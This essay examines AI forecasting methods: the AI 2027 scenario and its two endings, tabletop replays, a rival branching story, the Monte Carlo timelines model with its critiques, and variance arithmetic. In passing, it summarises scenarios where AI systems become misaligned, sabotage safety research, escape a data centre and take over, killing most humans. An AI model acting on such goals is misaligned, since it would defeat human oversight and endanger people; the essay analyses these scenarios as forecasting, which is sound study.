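Lifland summarised the plot in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The story starts in mid-2025. By early 2026, AI systems are making progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027, when they are close to fully automating programming, China steals the leading American company's model. AI systems then take over more and more of the research that improves them, and go from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year.

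They also become *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. People at the company notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

In one ending, the race continues. The AI systems build successors that share their goals, gain control of nearly everything by 2030, and kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. The two endings share much else, including a deal between the United States and China.

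The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland says they added the other ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because they worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

The two endings differ in cause, since people make a different decision in each and a safety method works in only one. But everything before the vote is the same, including the theft of the model and the speed of AI research. Together, the endings represent uncertainty about what people would do with dangerous AI in late 2027, but not about whether such AI would exist by then.

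### How 2027 became the date

The team started writing in early 2024, and the story's timing came from Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at the time. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long, multi-step tasks that require them to notice their mistakes and change approach. Developers had not done much training on such tasks, so he expected a few more factors of ten might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark that AI systems would still be failing after 2027 if the trends continued.

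The authors' medians moved, but the story's date did not:

| | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| About a year before publication | 2027 | mid-2030s |
| At publication | 2028 | about 2031 |
| In the 2026 interview | 2030 | 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. Lifland told Filan that all the team members still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. That is compatible with later medians, because the most likely year can come well before the median. He also said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making AI progress twice or half as fast, would have required a lot of rewriting.

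The team published several supporting forecasts with the story. They tied some of these to it much more closely than others:

- The team finished most of the computing-power forecast early and copied it into the story. These numbers were easy to adjust later without changing the plot.
- For the goals of the AI systems, the team listed several hypotheses and generally wrote the likeliest into the story.
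- The forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland says they were otherwise mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

So the date did not come from the timelines model, which the next section covers. A mistake in the model would therefore not remove Kokotajlo's original reasons for choosing 2027. The model also gives the story less support than it would if the team had built it first and based the story on its output.

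### Replaying the story with other people

The AI Futures Project has also run more than 30 sessions of a four-hour tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people act out what happens next. More than a dozen of these sessions, with hundreds of participants in total, informed *AI 2027*.

The exercise starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this moment because they think it is the last one in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures, which makes events much harder to predict.

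Most sessions end with superintelligence but get there in different ways. Sometimes governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not others. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated into a third world war.

Players also introduce causes the authors had not considered. In *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo told Sun about a session in which players used advanced AI to design reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about treaty violations, which made a treaty far easier to agree on. But the president also used the detectors to test his own staff's loyalty, and this led to a coup and a countercoup. The authors considered turning one of these games directly into their story, but decided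 to write it from scratch and borrow ideas from the games.

The replays therefore add more variety than changing dates would, because some of their futures depend on a mechanism that others lack. But they don't vary the first part of the story. No session can show AI progress stalling in 2026, for example, because every game begins after the stall would have happened. The share of games that end in war is also a poor estimate of the chance of war, because it depends on who plays.

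### A different kind of fork

Dean wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* on three Sundays and published it in November 2025. It follows a single storyline from 2026 to 2032. AI companies compete for users because user feedback helps them train better models, while China gradually learns to make its own advanced chips. In 2032, AI systems overtake human programmers, and the story splits into branches that differ in how fast AI improves after that.

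In the fast branch, AI helps invent algorithms that learn from much less data, and superintelligence follows within months. The United States is ahead but eventually loses control of its AI. In the slow branch, AI systems keep learning while people use them, so progress depends on data and on good judgement about which research to pursue. China builds more chips and robots, takes the lead and wins a war. Its superintelligence arrives in 2035 and stays under control.

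The fork in *AI 2027* is a committee's decision, while Dean's is an unanswered question about the technology, so his branches show more about how differently AI itself might develop.

But the speed of progress, the leading country, and whether people keep control all change together in Dean's branches. Dean reasons that a fast transition favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, and leaves less time to work out how to control AI, while a slow one gives China time to catch up and everyone more time for safety research. He also warns readers not to conclude that China is inherently better at preventing an AI takeover. Even so, neither branch shows what would happen if progress were slow and the United States stayed ahead.

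Dean suggests that other writers branch at the 30th and 70th percentiles of their own expected speed. Both branches are believable, but they leave a 30% chance of something faster than either and a 30% chance of something slower.

Writing the story also changed some of his views. After looking further into chipmaking equipment, he decided that China would probably progress more slowly than he had written. The dates in the story had been his median estimates but were now closer to his 30th percentile. He kept them and added a note, much as Kokotajlo's team had kept 2027.

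### Why likely steps make an unlikely story

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real stories often contain steps that are much less likely. *AI 2027* had to specify goals for its misaligned AI, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. If one of the ten steps has a 15% chance and the other nine stay at 80%, the whole story's chance drops to about 2%.

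The broad outcome can still be much more likely than the specific story. For example, AI systems with different goals from those in the story might also escape human control, so being wrong about the goals would not rule out a takeover. Asking which steps the conclusion depends on is more useful than multiplying the probabilities of every detail.

The dates have a separate problem. A step that normally takes a year can't finish more than a year early, but it could easily finish three years late. A *lognormal distribution* has this shape, with no values below zero and a long tail of slow outcomes. Take four successive steps whose durations are lognormal, each with a median of one year and a sigma of 0.8 (sigma measures the spread on a logarithmic scale). For a median of one year, the formulas are:

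Mode = e^(−σ²) = 0.53 years

Mean = e^(σ²/2) = 1.38 years

| | One step | Four steps added up | Correct figure for the total, if the steps are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.53 years | 2.1 years | about 4 years |
| Median | 1 year | 4 years | about 4.9 years |
| Mean | 1.38 years | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |

To estimate how long a series of steps will take, a writer can safely add only their mean durations. If the writer instead gives each of four independent steps its most likely duration, the storyline takes 2.1 years, but there is only about a 2% chance that the steps will be completed that quickly.

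The steps in an AI forecast are probably not independent, however. Lifland told Filan that the time until AI automates programming is closely related to the time from there to superintelligence, because both depend on how much improvement a given amount of computing power and research brings. If all four durations in the example always rose and fell together, 2.1 years would be the most likely total. But the median would still be four years and the mean 5.5, and the chance of finishing within 2.1 years would be about 21%. Correlation makes the quick story more reasonable as a mode, but that story is still a poor guide to when to expect the steps to finish.

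*AI 2027* avoided the simplest form of this mistake because its year came from an overall median, not from adding up steps. The unfinished sequel to the 2021 story may be a better example, because its takeover came about two years before Kokotajlo's median. The comparison is imperfect, since the takeover and the median may refer to different milestones, and Kokotajlo says the trends he was extrapolating pointed to those dates anyway.

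Choosing the most likely event at each point also makes a story too normal. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of these surprises, although he notes that critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

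What counts as "most likely" also depends on how the possibilities are grouped. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems have the goals their developers want, and a 60% chance that they have one of six other sets of goals, at 10% each. A writer who picks the most likely of all seven possibilities will describe an AI with the intended goals, but one who first decides whether the AI is misaligned, and then picks its goals, will describe a misaligned AI. Lifland says the team generally chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and filled in the details afterwards. This is sensible, but a different grouping might have led to a different plot.

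### What the detail is for

The forecasters know their stories are unlikely to come true as written. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of exactly this scenario is "extremely small" and described the scenario as one path through a branching tree of possible futures. He told Collier that stories should complement ordinary probability forecasts, not replace them.

He values writing the story because it exposes problems that a vague forecast can hide. A possibility may seem reasonable until somebody tries to describe it and can't fix the plot holes, or absurd until each step turns out to make sense. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, which Lifland helped write, adds that people may discover that two of their views contradict each other.

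For example, the authors spent some time trying to write a version of the slowdown ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. If they had only written "governments slow down and solve the problem", they might not have noticed how much it required. A convincing version may still exist that they didn't think of.

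Detail also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress may mean different things by those words, but if both write dated stories, they can find the month in which the stories diverge. Sarma and colleagues report that supporters of the method say it forces critics to name the steps they doubt. Sceptics reply that a story can be implausible even if each step is plausible. The arithmetic above supports the sceptics about the probability of the full story, but knowing which step to attack can still be useful to a critic.

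Some forecasters think the range of possible futures gets harder to describe the further ahead they look. They may not want to write scenarios at all, because a detailed path could make them seem more certain than they are. Kokotajlo's tree of futures is a partial answer, since a forecaster can write down one path without believing it's the only one. But readers can see only the few branches he has published.

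### Which objections rival scenarios would answer

Kokotajlo hoped other people would write the missing branches. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in its work, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about a forecast important enough to have made their story substantially different. It also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and named *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as existing stories that would have qualified.

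Kokotajlo told Sun that a scenario contest had drawn about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. In one, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope led to global governance. Kokotajlo wanted plausible stories that covered each period in turn and dealt with politics, ordinary life, the technology and how people would keep AI safe. A commenter on *Summary of our workshop on Post-AGI outcomes* had a similar complaint about a rival *Optimistic 2027* timeline, which "just ended too soon".

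More good scenarios would help address the objection that a single story suggests unwarranted confidence. At one of Kokotajlo's workshops, the organisers taped everybody's scenarios to a wall, ordered from the fastest AI progress to the slowest, so anyone walking past could see how much the writers disagreed. A reader who has seen only *AI 2027* has no such comparison, and its title probably adds to the impression of confidence. Lifland says the name is part of why people focused on the date more than the team had expected.

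The objection that both endings follow the same fast storyline up to the branch is harder to answer. In the story, AI takes about a year to get from automated programming to superintelligence. By the 2026 interview, Lifland's own median was two years, and he gave a 20% chance that it would take more than about ten. He said that slower transitions were plausible but in some cases harder to analyse, and that they felt less pressing because people would have time to deal with them later.

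If slow futures are harder to write about, published stories will tend to describe fast change even when their writers are unsure how fast it will be. Kokotajlo's 2021 post quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said he couldn't write a consistent year-by-year path for anything except "a ridiculously fast takeoff".

A rival scenario would answer this objection only if it diverged from the storyline early or used a different mechanism. *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* is unlikely to help, judging by its title. The Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau*, in which AI companies run short of good data and investors lose interest, would help much more. Dean's slow branch falls between the two, because AI still automates programming before the storyline branches but then takes about three years to reach superintelligence.

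Kokotajlo also invites people to accept most of *AI 2027* and write a new branch from the point where they disagree. This saves a lot of work, but each new branch inherits everything before that point. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, warns that anchoring can pull every narrative towards the first assumption its authors encounter. Twenty branches from late 2027 would look like a wide range of futures, but they would all depend on the same first two years. In 2025, Kokotajlo's team was planning two more branches that would split off earlier in the story, which would reduce this problem.

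Adding rival scenarios would do the least to correct the arithmetic. Each new story would also be a long chain of steps, and a collection of stories has no probabilities until somebody assigns them. If every writer gave each step its most likely duration, the new stories would also tend to finish too soon, and a reader might take their agreement as evidence for the early dates.

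## Varying the numbers inside one model

A forecaster can get probabilities from a single storyline by writing it as equations and running a Monte Carlo simulation. The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* works this way. Its critics and authors have since argued about how much of its forecast came from the input numbers and how much from the equations.

### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

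*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, defined as an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The simpler of the paper's two methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time.

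A Monte Carlo simulation starts with equations. Let H₀ be the time horizon today, H the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, and T the time it takes the horizon to double. If T stays constant, then:

n = log₂(H / H₀)

t = n × T

Here n is the number of doublings still to come, and t is how long they take.

The forecaster then gives each uncertain input a range. Lifland puts T between 2.5 and 9 months, with a central value of 4.5. He puts H between one month and 1,200 years, with a central value of ten years, counting 2,000 working hours as a year. Each range covers the middle 80% of a lognormal distribution.

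Next, the computer draws a value for each input and solves the equations. Suppose it draws a doubling time of three months and a required horizon of one year. Starting from 15 minutes, that takes about 13 doublings, or 39 months. On the next run it might draw a doubling time of six months and a required horizon of 100 years, which takes nearly 20 doublings, or almost ten years. After several thousand runs, the analyst sorts the results by date. The middle date is the median, and the share of runs that reach the required horizon by the end of 2027 is the model's probability of reaching it by then.

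Running a model more times gives a more precise estimate of what that model predicts. Lifland used 5,000 runs to test changes to his model. If 30% of 5,000 runs finish by some date, random sampling will typically move that figure by less than one percentage point. A million runs would reduce the error further, but they would all use the same equations, so they couldn't show that an equation was wrong.

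The April 2025 version kept several other things fixed. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR's measurements have wide error bars. No run included a major catastrophe, a serious disruption to supply chains, or a slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

### Three growth curves

Lifland and Jurkovic did not assume that the doubling time stays constant. They gave some weight to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a little to a *subexponential* curve, on which each takes 10% more. If d is the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one, the second equation becomes:

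t = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Lifland gave the constant and superexponential curves 45% each and the subexponential curve 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. They disagreed much more about the required horizon, which Jurkovic put at only a month and a half. The table uses their central values and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and leaves out the model's later adjustments.

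| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Time to reach 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9) | 29 months | 37 months |
| The same time (d = 1) | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10% more time than the last (d = 1.1) | 71 months | 168 months |

The choice of curve also determines how much the other inputs matter. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This disagreement makes a difference of about eight months on the superexponential curve, more than two years on the constant curve, and about eight years on the subexponential curve.

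But the numbers can matter as much as the choice of curve. With a constant curve and a required horizon of ten years, moving the doubling time from one end of its range to the other changes the wait from 41 months to 147, a bigger change than switching from the constant curve to the superexponential one.

The model then makes three adjustments. It adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they release. It also lets AI systems speed up the research that improves them. In Lifland's central estimates, AI systems make algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. Even the "constant" curve therefore speeds up when plotted against calendar time.

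### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland prefers the second method, which he and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a forecast of when AI systems will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people attempt for up to eight hours. The forecasters then list what such a system still couldn't do and estimate how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to supply their own estimates for the same model.

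| Gap (central estimate, in months) | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
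| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| **Median date for a superhuman coder** | **2027** | **2028** | **2032** |

The computer adds up the gaps in each run, then shortens the total to allow for AI systems helping with the research. It draws the gap sizes with a positive correlation, because if one of these skills is hard to build, the others probably are too.

All three columns use the same equations, yet the medians are five years apart. FutureSearch expected the first gap to close sooner than the other two forecasters did. Its later date comes from the gaps with the least data, especially working without feedback and "anything else".

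The "anything else" row is an attempt to quantify structural uncertainty. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI systems have crossed the old ones. One reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding than this one. Lifland's range for unknown gaps is one to 30 months, which covers a missing skill that takes two years to build but would be little help if the skill required an approach to AI that nobody had found.

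The forecast depends less on the benchmark than the method's name suggests. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and got a date of 2026, but the simulation used their own judgements instead. Jurkovic's 80% range ended in November 2026 and Lifland's at the start of 2031.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting mainly to its structure. titotal argued that the equations had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good test against past data, and that many other curves would fit the same points but give very different dates. The AI Futures Project replied that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, agreeing that many curves fit but defending the superexponential one.

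One of titotal's examples shows how strongly that curve affects the result. If the first doubling takes T = 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), even an infinite number of doublings takes only T / (1 − d) = 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula. Cutting it from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds* adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the constant curve but delay the superhuman coder by only about eight months on the superexponential curve.

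Lifland replies that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. He thinks doublings get easier because the systems have become more capable, so a system with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. This answers the nanosecond example reasonably well. It also means the inputs depend on each other in a way the original equations left out, so a user who varied only the starting horizon would get a misleading result.

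Lifland gives two reasons for expecting superexponential growth. If an AI system becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. He also thinks long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. A system that can already do a 1,000-year task should need few new skills for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of specialised knowledge.

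The first argument is about where the curve ends up. It doesn't show that the curve bends before AI systems become superhuman coders, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland concedes much of this, saying the team "didn't spend much time considering different functions" before publishing and so used a simple one.

He later tested the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without first working out what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. A curve with one fixed percentage can't match both, and he concludes that his curve is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was equally simple and fitted better, so he kept the same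 form for the next model, with a central value of 8%.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI systems had once made research *slower* than it would have been without them, which makes no sense. The cause was a programming mistake in how the research speed-up grows. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the speed-up should have been 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting this moved the median back by nine months. Every one of the thousands of runs had contained the mistake, so the spread of results gave no sign of it.

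With the correction, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the constant curve fits the earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project attributes the good fit largely to luck, because the team had not run the model backwards before publishing.

### How much the equations moved the date

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. He published the effect of each change, so readers can compare the effects of changing equations with those of changing numbers.

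In the time-horizon method, a new equation for research progress had the largest effect. It accounted better for diminishing returns and moved the median 13 months later. Letting the chance of superexponential growth rise as horizons get longer added another five months. Including uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added three, and including uncertainty about the 10% figure added one. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the new research equation added eight months, while individual changes to the numbers moved the median one to four months in either direction.

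These revisions and the nine-month correction together moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project considers revisions of this size normal in a young field, and argues that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. That is a fair reason to build a model but a weaker reason to trust the width of its range, since the original range did not measure how far the median would move once someone checked the equations.

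Both sides have some support. The spread between Jurkovic and FutureSearch shows that changing the numbers alone can move the date by five years. But forecasters can see that kind of disagreement in the ranges they write down, while they have to replace an equation to see its effect.

### Nineteen hours or ninety-three

The AI Futures Project writes in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". A constant doubling time gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the forecaster still has to decide which data points the line should go through.

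METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. It also gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. The last two columns of this table extend each trend by one year.

| Trend since | Doubling time | One year on, starting from 320 minutes | One year on, starting from 170 or 729 minutes |
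|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

A simulation that used only the trend since 2019 and drew the starting point from METR's interval would mostly give results between 10 and 44 hours. With the trend since 2024 instead, most results would fall between 49 and 211 hours, with no overlap. Drawing the doubling time from a range as well would not close the gap. METR's earlier data give a doubling time since 2019 of 162 to 223 days, which produces only 17 to 25 hours from the central starting point.

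A forecaster could treat the doubling time as an ordinary parameter and draw it from a range wide enough to include all three values. Lifland and Jurkovic did something like this when they chose 2.5 to 9 months. But the choice between 2019 and 2024 depends on whether the cause of progress changed. If it did, the older points describe a process that has ended; otherwise, the recent points may just reflect chance.

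*METR time horizons now 10x year* suggests a cause for the change in pace. It estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold recently, and expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small. If this is right, neither line holds for the whole year. Six months at the fast pace followed by six at the slow one would raise the time horizon from 320 minutes to about 42 hours, and the forecaster would know to watch how companies divide their spending.

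One careful forecaster has already underestimated progress by relying on the slower line. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer found the year's forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" a month after making them.

The measurements are also less precise than they look. METR changed its set of tasks for the January release, which was the main reason the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would reduce the 19 and 93 hours to about 15 and 74. The correction would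 also lengthen the recent doubling time somewhat, but the choice of trend would still matter much more.

### The later revisions

The AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model on December 31, 2025. Lifland told Filan that the model ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar because the inputs to AI progress will not keep growing at their present rate. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending and research staff through the 2030s, so a trend based on calendar time would be too fast if AI systems had not automated much work by then, and too slow if they had automated AI research.

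Lifland now assigns about a 90% probability to superexponential growth, twice his original weight. The change is smaller than it sounds because the new model also varies how strongly the curve bends. For example, if each doubling takes 99% as long as the one before, the 73 months in the earlier table become 68. He still names the shape of the curve and the horizon a superhuman coder needs as the approach's two biggest limitations.

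New measurements can show how fast the horizon is growing, but they can't directly show how long it needs to be. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, revised both estimates. In December 2025 the team's central estimate of the doubling time was 5.5 to 6 months, and by April it put it at 4 to 4.5 months. Over ten doublings, that difference alone makes the forecast date about 15 months earlier.

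Changing the required horizon changes the number of doublings needed to reach it. If each doubling takes 4.25 months, making the requirement eight times longer or shorter adds or removes three doublings, which moves the date by about 13 months. The date can move this way without any AI system improving, because the forecasters have only revised what the job demands. Readers who see only the new median in a headline can't tell which kind of change produced it.

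The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update uses three anchors: task length, how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue. This makes the forecast less dependent on METR's tasks, which is useful because the latest systems can already do most of them. If the three anchors gave different forecasts, the team would also learn that something was wrong with at least one of them.

### A forecast with the pauses left out

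The August update also assumes that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. No run of a forecasting model with this assumption can include such a pause, however widely the computer varies the numbers. The forecast is conditional on the assumption, so the pause doesn't make it wrong. But readers who want to know when something will actually happen also need an estimate of how likely a pause is and how long it would last.

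The 2025 forecasters handled the same problem by judgement. After running the model, they adjusted their medians for everything it left out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. Lifland moved from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. These adjustments are sensible, but a reader can't tell how much of Lifland's two years is for regulation, how much is for a recession and how much is for mistakes in the model. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* warns that working inside a model "makes it hard to consider every factor", and many driver-based scenarios are built around the excluded factors.

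### Adding rival equations

A Monte Carlo model becomes driver-based when it gives weight to rival equations as well as rival numbers, and the equations describe different causes. The computer first draws which set of equations to use and then draws the inputs for that set. If the sets have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the overall probability of reaching some milestone by a given date is:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

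Suppose a forecaster uses three sets of assumptions. In the first, AI systems take over research and progress accelerates. In the second, computing power limits progress, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. In the third, governments or companies pause development. The forecaster weights the sets at 40%, 40% and 20%. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2030 is 80% under the first set, 30% under the second and 10% under the third. (All of these numbers are invented.) The overall chance is then 46%. Assuming no pause would raise it to 55%.

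The forecaster should publish the result for each of the three futures as well as the 46% total. None of the three results is close to 46%, and a reader who saw only the total would not know that news about research automation or a pause should change it a lot.

The 2025 model only partly met this standard. Its three growth curves are competing equations, and Lifland's argument about planning skills gives the superexponential curve a cause that the constant one lacks. But the forecasters applied the same research speed-up to all three and excluded pauses from each.

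Two models can use different equations and still describe the same cause. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Comparing the two is a good way to find out whether the original's extra detail affects the dates. But the simplified version probably keeps most of the original's causal story, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the story is right. Comparing the original with Whitfill and colleagues' model would be a harder test, because that model has a different causal story.

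## How much uncertainty each method can represent

Once a forecaster has assigned probabilities to several storylines, a standard formula can separate the uncertainty within the storylines from the uncertainty about which one will come true. Sampling variations of a single storyline can measure only the uncertainty within that storyline. How much it misses depends on how far apart the other storylines are and whether their drivers tend to move together.

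### The law of total variance

Statisticians often measure spread by the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to read because it has the same units as the forecast. According to the law of total variance:

Total variance = average variance within storylines + variance between storyline averages

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

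Here Y is the quantity of interest, S is the storyline that comes true, and E is an average weighted by the storylines' probabilities. Let storyline i have probability wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and let μ be the mean across all of them. The formula then becomes:

Var(Y) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

A Monte Carlo simulation of one storyline estimates a single σᵢ², and the second sum is zero because there is only one storyline. The result may still be a good estimate of how uncertain the outcome would be if that storyline were right. High, low and base cases have the same problem in a cruder form. *Estimating the effect of future oil prices on petroleum engineering project investment* found that such cases give ranges far narrower than past oil prices would justify.

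When scenarios have no probabilities, readers can see how far apart the means μᵢ are, but they can't calculate the total uncertainty without the weights wᵢ. If each scenario is a single path, readers also lack the spreads within scenarios, σᵢ.

### Five years of effective compute

Effective compute is a convenient example because its growth rates can be added when expressed in powers of ten. The rates here are invented and slightly higher than those in the first section's table.

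In one storyline, training compute grows about fivefold a year (0.70 powers of ten) and algorithmic efficiency about threefold (0.48 powers of ten). After five years, effective compute has grown by 5 × (0.70 + 0.48) = 5.9 powers of ten, or about 800,000-fold.

The forecaster is unsure of both rates and gives each a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors are independent, but each rate stays constant for the whole period, so an error of 0.1 in the yearly rate grows to 0.5 after five years:

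σ = √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

That is about a factor of five in either direction. If each rate varied independently from year to year instead of staying constant, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would be only 0.32.

Now suppose the forecaster considers other causes. Investors might lose patience, slowing the growth of training compute to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year (about 1.6-fold). AI systems might take over much of the research, speeding up algorithmic improvement to 0.90 orders of magnitude a year (about eightfold). Each driver is equally likely to follow its old course or its new one.

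| Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.48 | 5.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 3.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 5.5 |

If the drivers are independent, the four storylines are equally likely and their mean is 5.7. The variance within each storyline is still 0.5 and the variance between them is about 2.67, for a total of about 3.17. The standard deviation is therefore 1.78, or a factor of about 60 in either direction. Sampling the original storyline would have captured only 16% of the total variance.

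The effect on the forecaster's range is just as large. If the errors are normally distributed, the original storyline's 80% range runs from 5.0 to 6.8. If all four storylines are equally likely, the outcome would fall inside that range only about 40% of the time.

A reader who had the four averages but no probabilities could calculate only the limits of the variance between storylines. The variance would be zero if one storyline were certain, and would reach its maximum of 5.29 if the fastest and slowest were equally likely and the other two impossible.

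### When drivers move together

So far the example has assumed that spending tells us nothing about algorithms. The formula for the variance between storylines shows how much depends on this:

Variance between storylines = 1.25² + 1.05² + 2ρ × 1.25 × 1.05

1.25 and 1.05 are the standard deviations that each driver's two possible courses produce over five years. The correlation ρ is 1 if the drivers always rise and fall together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if one driver always takes its fast course when the other takes its slow course.

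| Relationship between the drivers | Possible outcomes | Variance between storylines | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.4, 5.5, 5.9, 8.0 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| Rise and fall together | 3.4, 8.0 | 5.29 | 2.41 |
| Offset each other | 5.5, 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

Spending and algorithmic progress are likely to rise and fall together. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so a fall in compute growth from 0.70 to 0.20 would eventually cut algorithmic growth from 0.48 to about 0.14. Better algorithms can also increase spending, because they make AI products more profitable and attract investment. A recession could slow both by making firms cancel data centres and lay off researchers.

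But they could also offset each other. A company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to use the ones it has efficiently. Better algorithms could also reduce spending if customers already had as much AI as they wanted. Whether the two offset each other may depend on what caused the change. A shortage of chips might push researchers towards efficiency, while a loss of investor interest would probably leave less money for both chips and research.

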